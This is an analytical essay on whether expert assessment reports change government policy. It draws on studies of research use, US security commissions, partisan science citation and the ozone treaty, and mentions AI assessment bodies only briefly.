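# Do expert assessment reports change policy, and what does the record mean for AI?

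## What counts as an expert assessment, and as a shift in policy?

An expert assessment is an organised effort by experts to review what is known about a policy question and report it to decision makers. Governments and international bodies have commissioned such reviews for decades on the ozone layer, acid rain, climate change and public health, and now do so on artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, which appeared in 2025 and 2026, and the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. In the United States, the National Research Council, which runs studies for the country's national academies, produces more than 200 assessment reports a year, according to Cape, Coast & Islands NPR's *Experts Assessing Experts* (2019). Social scientists have argued since the 1970s about whether such work changes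 what governments do.

### The main kinds of assessment

The US National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007), which compared eight past assessment processes, defines an assessment more fully, as a collective, deliberative process in which experts review and synthesise scientific knowledge because somebody needs it for a decision. A single study is therefore not an assessment, however famous it becomes. The report also stresses that the process counts as well as the document. Some assessments never yield a report, and where officials and affected groups take part, the meetings may influence them as much as the text does.

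The main kinds differ in who organises the work and for whom:

- A standing international panel reports at intervals to many governments at once. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate science, impacts and possible responses, and supplies findings on request to the parties to the UN climate convention.
- For a national academy report, an academy appoints a temporary committee of scientists to answer a set question. The US academy's 1979 report on carbon dioxide concluded that doubling the gas in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C.
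- A government commission can put scientists and politicians on the same body. Germany's Enquete Kommission on protecting the atmosphere did so, and reported in 1988 and 1991 on what ozone loss and climate change meant for the country.
- A regulator's advisory committee reviews the science behind a particular agency's rules. In the United States the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee does this for the air quality standards of the Environmental Protection Agency.

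Some assessments on this list are tied much more closely to a specific decision than others. The clean air committee advises one agency on one set of limits, so an outsider can compare its advice with the final rule. The IPCC addresses nearly every government in the world, often when no particular decision is pending.

Assessments also differ in content. *Diversity of Assessments and Their Potential Contributions*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2007 volume, sorts them into process, impact, response and integrated assessments. The expert panels of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, divide their work in much the same way. One covers the atmospheric science, another the effects of ozone loss, and another the technology and cost of replacing the harmful chemicals. Integrated assessments combine such questions. A regulator choosing which chemicals to ban can do more with a study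 of substitutes than with a study of the stratosphere, but the case for banning any of them might depend on the study of the stratosphere.

### Three kinds of use

The American sociologist Carol Weiss set out seven meanings of research "use" in a 1979 paper, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. Later writers commonly work with three: instrumental, conceptual and symbolic.

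Instrumental use means that a finding directly changes a particular decision. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) gives the example of the US census, where officials put the population counts into a formula that determines how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives. Few decisions have such a formula. Without one, Weiss argued, instrumental use requires a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. The findings must also be clear and well supported, reach those people while they are still deciding, and not conflict with strong political interests. Weiss thought it "wildly optimistic" to expect all these conditions to coincide routinely.

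In conceptual use, findings slowly change how people understand a problem and its possible solutions. Weiss wrote in 1977 that officials turn to research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". The 1979 carbon dioxide report is a plausible example. A second academy committee confirmed its warming range in 1983 and the IPCC repeated the range in 1990, so much of the later argument about climate policy started from those numbers, even though the report obliged no government to act. Weiss called this gradual influence of ideas on policy "knowledge creep". *The political use of knowledge in the policy process* (Daviter, 2015) quotes her estimate that decision makers may need "5 or 10 years or more" to respond to consistent evidence. She did not assume that the process improves policy. Oversimplified and mistaken ideas spread in the same way, and she coined the word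 "endarkenment" for the result.

Symbolic use means citing a report to justify, delay or lend authority to a position the user already holds. In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge*, the political scientist Christina Boswell asks why governments keep paying for research whose findings they then disregard. Electoral pressure or lack of time might explain why they disregard the findings, but not why ministries keep commissioning the research. She argues that research is valuable to them in two other ways. An organisation that visibly consults experts looks competent, which strengthens its claim to money and jurisdiction (she calls this the legitimising function). Research also lends weight to one side's existing preference in a dispute (the substantiating function).

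Boswell's example is the European Migration Network, which the European Commission's justice department set up in 2002 with the stated aim of supplying research to improve immigration policy. For *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, Boswell (2008) interviewed officials, collected questionnaires and sat in on the network's meetings. Few officials in the department knew of the network's studies, apart from the handful who ran it, and those drafting proposals drew on other sources. Meanwhile, the Commission printed large numbers of glossy brochures and posted the first reports to members of the European Parliament. Boswell had picked a department where she expected symbolic use, and she offered the case only as a first probe of the theory. It is good evidence that symbolic use happens, but it doesn't show how common it is.

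Symbolic use can still have value. The National Research Council committee pointed out in 2012 that a minister who argues from evidence makes that evidence harder for opponents to ignore. Daviter argues that scholars have focused too narrowly on after-the-fact justification. Rival agencies also use expertise to contest who controls an issue. If traffic fumes are treated as a health problem instead of a transport problem, a different ministry may end up in charge, and quite different policies may follow.

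In practice these uses overlap. The 2012 committee doubted that officials could say exactly how they had used a piece of research, and Boswell found that senior managers and network staff valued the same network for different reasons. "Use" therefore describes what one person did with a report on one occasion, and people can use the same report in all three ways at the same time.

A shift in policy is harder to identify than a new law. It can be a treaty, an emission limit, a budget line or a change in which options officials take seriously, and new laws sometimes shift policy very little. In 1985 an international conference of scientists at Villach, Austria, announced a consensus that the world could warm more in the first half of the twenty-first century than ever before in human history. Only then did the US Senate take up the issue, and in 1987 Congress passed the Global Climate Protection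 Act, which authorised the Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department to develop climate policy. The act would count as a success in a tally of new laws, but Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush kept control of climate policy inside the White House and so, by the National Academies committee's account, limited what the act could do.

### Why influence is hard to prove

A law that follows a report may have had another cause. Decision makers weigh economic analyses, public opinion and party interest alongside the science, and the National Academies committee judged it "virtually impossible" to separate an assessment's effect from these other influences. Politics can also shape research. *Rethinking policy 'impact'* (Boswell and Smith, 2017) reviews a large body of theory in which this happens through what funders pay for and which findings officials pick up. An official who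 already wants to regulate has good reason to commission a report first. The law then comes after the report, as it would if the report had caused it, but the official's wish to regulate led to both.

It is just as easy to make the opposite error and call a report a failure too soon. If knowledge creep takes a decade, a report that seems to have failed after one year may still influence policy. Boswell and Smith warn that tracing research to one policy outcome tends to miss this diffuse influence. The warning is fair, but it can become an excuse, because nobody can refute the claim that a neglected report will eventually matter unless its defenders say beforehand what effects they expect to see.

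Many researchers have responded by studying how users perceive an assessment, which is much easier to measure. They ask about salience, credibility and legitimacy. Salience is whether a user sees the report as answering a question they face, in time to use it. Credibility is whether the user believes its facts and reasoning meet scientific standards. Legitimacy is whether the user sees the process as fair, unbiased and attentive to their concerns. McFadgen and Huitema (2017), in *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy*, used these qualities to judge 14 Dutch trial projects on adapting to climate change, with more than 70 survey responses. They chose perceptions because so many other factors come between evidence and a decision. But such a survey measures only opinion, and an official can find a report relevant, sound and fair and still vote against its conclusions.

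### Four checks

Four checks make claims of influence easier to judge, though each has a weakness.

*Timing.* A report did not produce any parts of a policy that were already drafted when it arrived. The European Migration Network published a study of reception systems for asylum seekers in May 2006, when the European directive on the subject was already in force, so the study cannot have shaped that directive. Publication dates can mislead, though. Experts talk to officials and share drafts while an assessment is under way, so the date when the work began matters too.

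One test is whether the text of the law uses the report's concepts. The best evidence is a specific threshold, category or unusual phrase that the experts introduced and that no earlier government paper contains. This shows that the drafters consulted the report, but they may have borrowed its language to justify a choice they had made on other grounds.

Participants' testimony about what moved them can include things that no document records, though participants also have reputations to protect. The managers of the migration network told Boswell that it fed into policy, but their colleagues who worked on policy did not confirm this. Academics can also have money at stake. Boswell and Smith note that Britain's national appraisal of university research had begun to base 20% of its scores on case studies of impact outside academia. The most useful witness is usually someone who opposed the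 policy and gave way.

*Comparison* means checking what happened without such a report, either in another country or in parts of the same law that the experts never discussed. This is the most direct check on what would have happened anyway. But no two places are quite alike, and officials in the comparison country may have read the report too.

An invented case shows how the checks combine. A country's environment ministry asks the national academy to assess smoke from household wood stoves. In March, the academy's committee reports that a fifth of the stoves were built before 1995 and that these give off 70% of the smoke. In November, parliament passes a law that bans the sale of new stoves that exceed an emission limit and requires owners to remove any pre-1995 stove when they sell their house. The minister tells reporters that the government has followed the science.

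The ministry's files contain a draft of the sales ban from the previous summer, before the academy had appointed its committee, so the committee did not cause the ban. The removal duty first appears in a draft from May. Its 1995 cut-off is a strong textual trace, because the committee chose that year from its own reading of the test data and no earlier ministry paper mentions it. The minister credits the academy with the whole law, but this is weak evidence. Much stronger evidence comes from a finance ministry official who had fought the removal duty as too expensive and says that the 70% figure ended the argument. But another official recalls that stove makers lobbied hard for the duty because they would sell a new stove for every old one removed.

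The country next door has similar winters and the same stove makers, but had no assessment. It banned the sale of dirty stoves in the same year, because a regional treaty that binds both countries required it. It did nothing about old stoves, although the makers lobbied there as well. So the treaty probably led to the sales ban, and the minister's appeal to science on that point was symbolic use. The removal duty looks like instrumental use, though the neighbour may have had fewer old stoves.

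Now suppose that parliament had rejected the removal duty and everyone had forgotten the report by the end of the year. Nine years later, a new government offers households grants to scrap stoves built before 1995. Anyone who had checked in the first year would have recorded that the report failed. By the ninth year, timing rules out few other explanations for the grants, and most of the witnesses have retired. The cut-off year is the best evidence left, and somebody would have to trace it through the ministry's papers to learn whether officials took it from the academy or from a stove maker's catalogue.

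## How often does expert evidence change what governments do?

Tracing one law back to one report, as in the example of the wood stoves, takes so much work that researchers have rarely done it for enough reports to calculate a success rate. *Information as Influence* (Clark, Mitchell, Cash and Alcock, 2002) gives the broadest judgement on environmental assessments. It draws on the Social Learning Group, an international team that had compared how countries came to deal with acid rain, ozone loss and climate change. It concludes that few assessments are influential, and that those few usually have their influence indirectly, by affecting how an issue develops over the years.

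This is a judgement from case histories, not a calculated rate. Calculating one would require a list of every assessment, including the forgotten ones, and a single test of influence that suited them all. Researchers have measured narrower things, such as how often cities keep using a letter that worked in a trial, or how often governments act on a commission's recommendations, but none of these rates measures how often expert assessments change policy.

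### Cheap measures that nobody opposes

Brazil has 5,570 municipalities, each with an elected mayor who has wide powers over local policy, so researchers can run experiments on heads of government there. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two, covering 2,150 municipalities in total. The larger one involved 1,818 mayors due to attend a convention in Brasília in 2016. The team invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter explained the results of randomised trials in which such letters had raised payment, and gave the mayors a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the team asked local officials whether their municipality sent reminder letters. In the control group, 32% did. Attending the session raised the probability that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage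 points.

Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, and the 10-point rise is the effect on those who did. Across everyone invited, the rise must have been nearer 4 points. Because invitations were random, keener mayors seeking out the research can't explain the result. It is less clear that the evidence itself persuaded them. Some mayors may simply have learned that such letters exist, and a recommendation without the evidence, from the same trusted organisers, might have worked as well. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They were able to test a third, that the session merely drew attention to tax collection. If so, mayors might also have made more use of another common tool, financial incentives for paying tax, but the study found no such rise.

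To study beliefs, the team ran a smaller experiment with 764 officials, mostly mayors. The officials estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, saw the result of a real evaluation and then estimated again. In the first round, their estimates moved on average a little over a third of the way towards the study's figure. But 28% of officials did not change their estimate and 15% moved away from the study's figure, although the coarse answer scale may account for some of this. Officials gave larger studies more weight, but not nearly enough by the team's rough calculation. A Colombian study had about 11 times as many participants as a Jamaican one, but officials gave it less than twice as much weight.

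Officials can accept a finding without acting on it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examined whether 30 US cities adopted what they had tested in 73 randomised trials. The cities ran the trials between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that tests small changes to official communications, known as nudges. A city might send half of its traffic offenders the usual letter about unpaid fines and the other half a simpler one. Starting in March 2021, the researchers asked every department involved what it had sent out since its trial. The cities had adopted a tested version in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27%.

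The strength of the evidence made surprisingly little difference. Cities adopted 25% of the nudges that had appeared to backfire, 25% of those with a positive but statistically insignificant result, and 30% of the clear successes. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17% in the bottom third of trials to 38% in the top third. With only 73 trials, the researchers could not rule out that this rise was due to chance, but the data does not suggest that cities ignored the results altogether. Before publishing, the team asked 118 people, mostly academics and staff of nudge units, to forecast the findings, and they expected a much steeper rise, from 13% to 49%.

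The forecasters were further off about the factor that turned out to matter most, whether the city was already sending the communication before the trial. When a trial modified an existing letter or email, the city kept the new version in 14 of 21 cases (67%). When a trial introduced a new communication, the city kept it in only 6 of 52 (12%). Forecasters had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points, but it was 55. Nobody randomly assigned trials to use existing or new communications, so unmeasured differences between the trials might explain part of the gap. But the gap remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city, and it was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send.

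DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. A department that already posts a notice about fines has the staff and routine to do so, and only has to change the wording. A new message requires a decision to send anything at all, and the cities that dropped one generally sent nothing in its place. City contacts still recalled the results correctly in 14 of the 15 cases the researchers could check, some of them years later. When asked what would help them adopt successful nudges, city employees rated priority from decision makers near the top and stronger evidence among the least helpful.

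It is hard to think of easier conditions for acting on evidence. The changes were cheap, the results came from the city's own residents, and the staff who would have to use a new letter had helped to write it. The cities had also dealt with legal and political objections before the trial began, and no industry lobbies against a clearer letter about parking fines. An assessment that recommends closing coal plants has none of these advantages.

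Only 45% of the trials produced a clear success, so full adoption would not have been the right target. Even so, the researchers estimate that the cities obtained just a third of the improvement they would have had from adopting every effective nudge. Removing the usual political obstacles is evidently not enough to get evidence adopted. Costly and contested recommendations won't necessarily have an adoption rate below 27%, because low stakes also make a measure easy to neglect. A mayor is unlikely to lose an election over a reminder letter, but a report on a lethal hazard can get a minister's attention.

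Adoption rates in other settings vary widely. DellaVigna and colleagues list one study in which 24% of 41 innovations funded by the US aid agency each reached more than a million people. In another study they list, China's central government extended 54% of 633 regional policy experiments to the whole country. The definitions of adoption differ too much for an average of these rates to be meaningful.

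### Recommendations from national commissions

National commissions deal with larger and more disputed questions. For *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2011), the American political scientist Jordan Tama compiled data on all 51 US commissions that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006. He later extended the dataset to January 2009, for a total of 55. These commissions were temporary advisory bodies, often full of former politicians and officials, so they only partly resemble scientific panels. Tama checked whether the government adopted the recommendations each report emphasized most within two years of its release.

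Tama and Kirchhoff (2019), in *What Makes Commissions Successful*, summarised the results for the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. After a crisis such as a terrorist attack, the government had fully adopted 56% of a commission's main recommendations and partly adopted another 15%. For "agenda commissions", which Congress or the executive had set up without a crisis, the figures were 31% and 17%. The AI commission was an agenda commission, and Tama and Kirchhoff told its members to expect some government action on about half of their recommendations.

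Tama also found that commissions did better when the executive branch created them and when they had a narrow mandate. Congress takes longer to appoint members, so the pressure for reform may have passed by the time the commission reports. A commission with a narrow mandate can finish sooner and has fewer interests to satisfy. These tendencies have large exceptions. The 9/11 Commission had a broad mandate from Congress, yet it scored highest when Tama asked commission members, staff and officials to rate each body's impact from one to five, with 4.61 against a median of 2.95. But it followed a crisis, its members reported unanimously, and they lobbied for their proposals long after the commission had closed.

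A crisis can also prompt a government to act on a report it had ignored. In January 2001 a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned of a direct attack on American soil and proposed a new homeland security agency. Tama's *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011) recounts that the press hardly covered the report and the new Bush administration largely ignored it. After the attacks that September, Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill based on its main proposal, and the Department of Homeland Security came into being in November 2002, just inside the two-year limit. "If the commission hadn't existed, the department wouldn't exist," one congressional aide told Tama. The Iraq Study Group's main proposals missed that limit. President Bush rejected them in 2006, and Barack Obama took them up as his own plan for Iraq but did not become president until 2009.

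Tama's percentages don't measure how much of this adoption the commissions caused, because the government might have done the same things anyway. Most of the ideas were not new, as Tama accepted in his reply to reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012). For example, Congress created the post of director of national intelligence in 2004 after the 9/11 Commission proposed it, but the post had been under discussion since at least 1971. Tama argued in his reply that a unanimous bipartisan commission can give an old idea the backing it lacked. If so, commissions matter more for the political cover they provide than for what they find out.

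The effect of crisis is also hard to interpret. An attack that leads a president to appoint a commission also puts pressure on the president to act, so some of the gap between 56% and 31% would probably exist even if no commission had met. Governments don't appoint commissions at random, either. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance*, a study of Chile from 1990 to 2022, argues that commissions help governments escape blame, but that governments avoid them when handing authority to experts looks too risky. A government might adopt little of a commission's advice if it appointed the commission mainly to escape blame, or nearly all of it if it had already settled on a reform.

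The reviewers raised two further objections. One was that adoption is weak evidence that a reform worked, or even that anyone carried it out. Congress created the intelligence director but withheld much of the authority over budgets and staff that the 9/11 Commission had wanted. Amy Zegart, a political scientist who counted only recommendations that agencies had implemented, found that intelligence commissions had minimal influence in the 1990s. Tama replied that commissions usually disband long before implementation, and that the 1990s lacked the right kind of crisis. Both points are reasonable, but Zegart's test is better for judging results.

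Loch Johnson, who had worked for one of the commissions, doubted the ratings. Tama had as few as two interviews for some commissions. A commission on terrorism led by Paul Bremer scored above the median even though, by Tama's own account, the government adopted none of its main recommendations in the following year and a half.

The more recent Cyberspace Solarium Commission seems to have done better than the average agenda commission, though not dramatically. Congress created it in 2018 with a broad mandate and no particular crisis to respond to. According to *Recipe for Success* (2025), Congress and the executive implemented, at least in part, 58% of its 82 recommendations within two years of its report. The paper's publisher, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), is a think tank that houses the commission's successor, so it has an interest in the commission's reputation. The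 paper compares the 58% with Tama's 31%, but that lower figure counts only full adoption. A fairer comparison is with the 48% of agenda commissions' main recommendations that the government adopted in full or in part.

Four serving members of Congress sat on the commission, including the chair of an armed services subcommittee. Its staff turned 54 of the recommendations into draft legislation and offered the drafts for inclusion in the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress reliably passes. Nine months after the report, the bill for 2021 contained 22 of the commission's provisions. Much as a city can add text to the fines letter it already posts every month, legislators only had to add text to a bill that was going ahead anyway.

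### Who cites which science

Citation data cover far more documents than any of these studies, but they are further from an actual decision. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025) identified the scientific papers cited in about 49,000 reports and hearings from US congressional committees and 191,000 publications from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. Across both sources combined, the share of documents that cited at least one scientific paper grew from under 20% in 1995 to more than 35% in 2020.

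The two parties contributed unequally to this growth. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as right-leaning ones. The two sides also cited largely different papers, with only 5 to 6% of papers cited by both. The expected overlap by chance was 12 to 13%, which the researchers estimated by shuffling the party labels while keeping each paper's number of citations the same.

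The gap persisted when Furnas and colleagues paired documents with almost identical titles, which suggests that it doesn't arise simply because the parties work on different subjects. In one pair, the left-of-centre Urban Institute and the right-of-centre Employment Policies Institute had both written about the minimum wage. Together they cited 62 papers, only one of which appeared in both documents. The Urban Institute cited work on how the minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the Employment Policies Institute cited work almost entirely on jobs. Each could have reported its own papers accurately and still left its readers unaware of the evidence the other cited. An expert assessment is supposed to cover both sets of evidence in one document.

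By Furnas and Wang's count in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (2026), both sides had cited 6.7% of the papers, against the 14.1% expected by chance. The papers cited by both tended to be older and much more prominent among scientists. Overlap was concentrated in subjects such as public finance and healthcare costs, and was scarce on race, gender and the environment. It was about half the expected rate in economics, energy and pharmacology, and lowest in computer science and the humanities, at 20 to 25% of the expected rate. The computer science figure is only a weak warning for AI assessments, because the field includes a great deal besides AI and the congressional data end with the Congress that sat until January 2021, before most of today's arguments about AI regulation.

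Citations are an imperfect measure of influence. Much of the congressional material consists of hearing transcripts and witness statements, so the person citing a paper is often a witness who has no vote. A politician may also decide first and then look for a supporting paper, which is known as symbolic use. Furnas said in Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science?* (2026) that when both sides cite a paper, one may cite it favourably and the other unfavourably. A report can also influence policy without being cited, as when a legislative aide reads it and drops a clause from a bill.

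The party labels are also rough, because Furnas and Wang assigned each committee document to the majority party. A paper that a Democratic witness cited before a Republican-led committee therefore counts as cited by Republicans. This probably makes the overlap between the parties in Congress look larger than it is.

The citation studies are more useful as evidence of which science each side is willing to cite publicly. Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional staff, civil servants and lobbyists. In that survey, 61% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans rated the US National Academies "very trustworthy" on matters of public policy. The Democrats are therefore much more likely than the Republicans to believe an academy report, whatever its contents.

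### What the methods agree on

The headline figures do not measure the same thing:

| Study | What the researchers counted | Result | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hjort and colleagues | Municipalities sending tax reminder letters | 32% in the control group; 10 points more after the session | 15–24 months later |
| DellaVigna and colleagues | Trials whose nudge the city went on to use | 27% | 2–6 years later |
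| Tama and Kirchhoff | Commissions' main recommendations adopted in full | 56% after a crisis, 31% otherwise | Within 2 years |
| Furnas and Wang | Papers cited by both parties | 6.7%, against 14.1% expected | Documents from 1995 to 2021 |

The studies that followed actual decisions found that, without a crisis, governments fully adopt a sizeable minority of what researchers and commissions offer them. That fits the 2002 conclusion about environmental assessments reasonably well, given that Tama's rates include reforms that would have happened anyway. The closeness of 27% and 31% isn't meaningful, though, because a city department keeping a letter has little in common with Congress reorganising the intelligence agencies.

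The Brazilian and American experiments may have found effects of similar size, even though information changed policy in Brazil and staff in the US cities mostly did nothing with theirs. About 68% of the Brazilian control group sent no letters. If the same was true of the mayors who attended the session, a rise of 10 points means that it persuaded roughly 15% of those who would not otherwise have sent them. The US cities kept 12% of their new communications. The two figures come from different designs and could be close by accident, but both suggest that sound evidence for a cheap new measure is enough to persuade perhaps one government in seven or eight.

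There is also some agreement about what makes evidence more likely to change policy. It helps if officials can add a recommendation to an existing routine, as they could with the fines letter and the annual defence bill. A crisis also forces leaders to give a subject priority, which the city employees said they lacked. The quality of the evidence had at most a modest effect in the US cities, and Tama found that a commission's political credibility mattered more than its expertise. But Brazilian officials in the belief experiment did respond to the size of a study, so better evidence may change minds more readily than it changes policy.

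None of these researchers followed a large scientific assessment like the IPCC's, and none looked for conceptual use. The longest follow-up, in the US cities, lasted six years. A report that influenced policy through what Weiss calls knowledge creep would probably count as a failure in Tama's data.

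## When have assessments helped to change regulation?

Assessments of the ozone layer are the best-known case of large scientific reviews helping to change regulation. According to *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Parson, 2002), the 1987 Montreal Protocol and its amendments cut the use of ozone-depleting chemicals by 95% in 15 years. But the companies that made these chemicals also came to see a profit in replacing them, and researchers still disagree about whether the experts or the profits mattered more.

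### From the first warning to the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, an American company and the world's largest producer of CFCs at the time, pledged to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

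Over the next decade assessments slowed regulation as well as encouraging it. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, recount that the US Environmental Protection Agency had already restricted CFCs in spray cans when a National Academy of Sciences report forecast a 16% loss of ozone. In 1980 the agency proposed to extend the limits to other uses. In 1982 and 1983 the academy lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4%. Pressure for new rules faded and DuPont stopped funding its research on alternatives, though the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules anyway. Studies of substitutes did not help regulators either. In 1979 the Rand Corporation concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25% at any price, and an academy committee put the limit at 50%.

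Forecasts of ozone loss became more worrying in 1985. According to *Synthesis of the Reports* (1999), a review for the UN Environment Programme, scientists could not yet distinguish any loss caused by CFCs from natural variation, but they predicted substantial losses within decades if emissions kept growing. In May 1985, British scientists reported a severe and unexpected thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole, which nobody could then explain.

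In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, combined the company's knowledge of rising CFC production with models similar to those in a 1985 assessment by the World Meteorological Organization. Almost every scenario showed a significant loss of ozone. That September DuPont announced that it would support an international limit on CFCs, and a year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut.

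Governments signed the treaty before anyone had shown that CFCs caused the ozone hole, contrary to some popular accounts. The aircraft measurements that tied the hole to chlorine came out just afterwards. The 1985 assessment was published early enough to influence the treaty, and DuPont's use of similar models is good evidence that it reached even a company with strong reasons to doubt it. But DuPont's scientists recommended only holding production at its existing level, so their analysis can't explain why the treaty required a 50% cut.

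In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter, which the standard models had not predicted. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed advised the head of DuPont's CFC division to curtail production, and in less than a week the company announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

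Historians describe the panel's findings differently. Maxwell and Briscoe write that the panel further confirmed the link between chlorine and the ozone hole. *Ozone and climate governance* (Grundmann, 2018) says the panel agreed that ozone was declining around the world but did not agree on the cause. Both accounts may be right, because Maxwell and Briscoe also call the northern losses "unexplained at this time". On either account, DuPont acted before scientists had settled every question it had earlier cited as a reason to wait.

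### Persuasion or profit

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) gives most of the credit to a network of atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials, which he calls an epistemic community. Drawing on more than 35 interviews, he argues in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* that the network gathered evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. Its most important success was influencing the United States and DuPont, because other governments and companies then had to adjust to what those two did.

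McFarland's role fits this account well. But a diagram of Haas's network, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists two US State Department officials, John Negroponte and the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, alongside Rowland and Molina. If Benedick belongs to the network, the claim that the network influenced the American position is partly true by definition. It is more useful to ask why officials with these views prevailed in an administration that disliked regulation.

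Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont's commercial interests were a major reason for the regulation of CFCs. The American restrictions on spray cans had left US producers with too much capacity, and for more than a decade they could not raise the price of CFCs in real terms. European companies kept selling CFCs for aerosols. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the two main CFCs, and it had the laboratories to develop them. Customers would not pay that much while the old chemicals were available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs everywhere.

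DuPont's executives denied that money influenced the decision to phase out CFCs. One told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect of the phase-out during the week of the decision. They had an obvious reason to say this, and Maxwell and Briscoe point out that the company had already turned towards substitutes in 1986. A manager at the British producer ICI also saw little new in the announcement, since it had been clear for some time that CFCs would be phased out. As a competitor, though, he may have wanted to play down DuPont's achievement.

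Profit explains less well why DuPont changed its position when it did. Margins on CFCs had been poor since the late 1970s, but when regulators threatened wider controls in 1980, DuPont helped to organise an industry alliance against the controls. By 1986 there was an ozone hole, a stronger scientific case and a real prospect of strict American rules. Substitutes looked profitable only after assessments and public alarm had made regulation look likely. Maxwell and Briscoe accept this, and say that scientific knowledge, political pressure and economic incentives were all necessary.

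DuPont's profits were also less secure than the theory suggests, so the company probably didn't control the outcome. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and set an eventual ban on the most widely used substitute. Electronics companies, which had bought the most profitable CFC, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or changed their process so that the boards needed no cleaning.

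Another common argument is that the treaty was easy because cheap substitutes already existed. The economist Eugenie Dugoua tested this in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (2025). She counted US patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 promising substitutes, and compared them with counts for chemicals that had similar industrial uses but were unrelated to ozone. Few patents mentioned the substitutes before 1987, and the number was not rising. After the treaty, the number rose by about 400% relative to the comparison chemicals. A second method, which builds a closer match from a weighted mix of those chemicals, gave an increase of about 135%.

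Patents rose gradually after the treaty was signed. Dugoua argues that they would have jumped immediately if companies had finished the research earlier and kept it secret. Chemists had known most of the molecules for decades but did not know enough about how toxic these were or how to adapt equipment to them. These gaps in knowledge reconcile her results with DuPont's claim to have identified alternatives in the 1970s, all of which had then proved too toxic or too expensive.

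Dugoua's data can't separate the treaty's effect from those of later events, because the increase in patents became statistically significant in 1989, after the protocol, the Trends Panel's report and DuPont's announcement. She checked whether consumer pressure was responsible, and found a similar increase for substitutes that were never used in consumer products. So there is good evidence that substitutes were not ready in 1987, but it is less clear which event in the next 18 months got companies to work on them.

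### The technology panels

The treaty provided for regular expert reviews, and governments set up the first panels late in 1988, including one to assess technology. Its organisers decided that companies knew most about replacing CFCs, and divided the work by use, such as refrigeration, foams or solvents. Most members came from companies that used CFCs. CFC producers were excluded until after the first assessment because negotiators distrusted them.

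Parson considers this panel central to the treaty's success. It repeatedly reported that countries could cut further and faster than people had thought, and its estimates were usually accurate or a little cautious. Companies sent good engineers because they needed help to meet the 50% cut, and the panel let rivals work on shared problems with protection from competition law. Members also had conflicting interests. A company selling one substitute would attack exaggerated claims for another, and companies that had to pay for the change had reason to object if the panel recommended going too fast.

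Parson's explanation can apply only to the later amendments, because the panel did not exist in 1987. UNEP presents the panels' findings alongside those amendments. In London in 1990, governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out. Over the next two years, the technology panel identified enough substitutes for CFCs to be almost completely phased out between 1995 and 1997. In Copenhagen in 1992, governments moved the final date for industrialised countries from 2000 to 1996.

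The dates match closely, but President George H. W. Bush had already announced that American production would end by the end of 1995. In 1991, DuPont executives had urged the US government to end production sooner. The technology panel may have persuaded other countries that the earlier date was realistic, or it may have confirmed what DuPont, the largest producer, and the United States, which had the largest delegation, already wanted.

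Methyl bromide, a pesticide used to fumigate soil, is a clearer example of assessments influencing regulation. The original treaty did not cover it. Between the London and Copenhagen meetings, scientists identified it as a significant threat to ozone, and the Copenhagen amendment then froze its use in industrialised countries. After the technology panel found alternatives for most uses, governments tightened the schedule. Members of the panels wrote UNEP's review of their own work, and the order of findings and decisions does not prove that one caused the other. But it is hard to see why diplomats would have added this pesticide if scientists had not drawn attention to it.

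The failed studies of 1979 covered the same chemicals and also consulted industry, yet they reported that deep cuts were impossible. Companies then hoped to prevent regulation, while the members of the later panel had to comply with it. Parson also found that when the panel's members believed they could block further controls, participation was poor and the reports were technically weak. A good technology assessment may therefore depend on rules that governments have already adopted.

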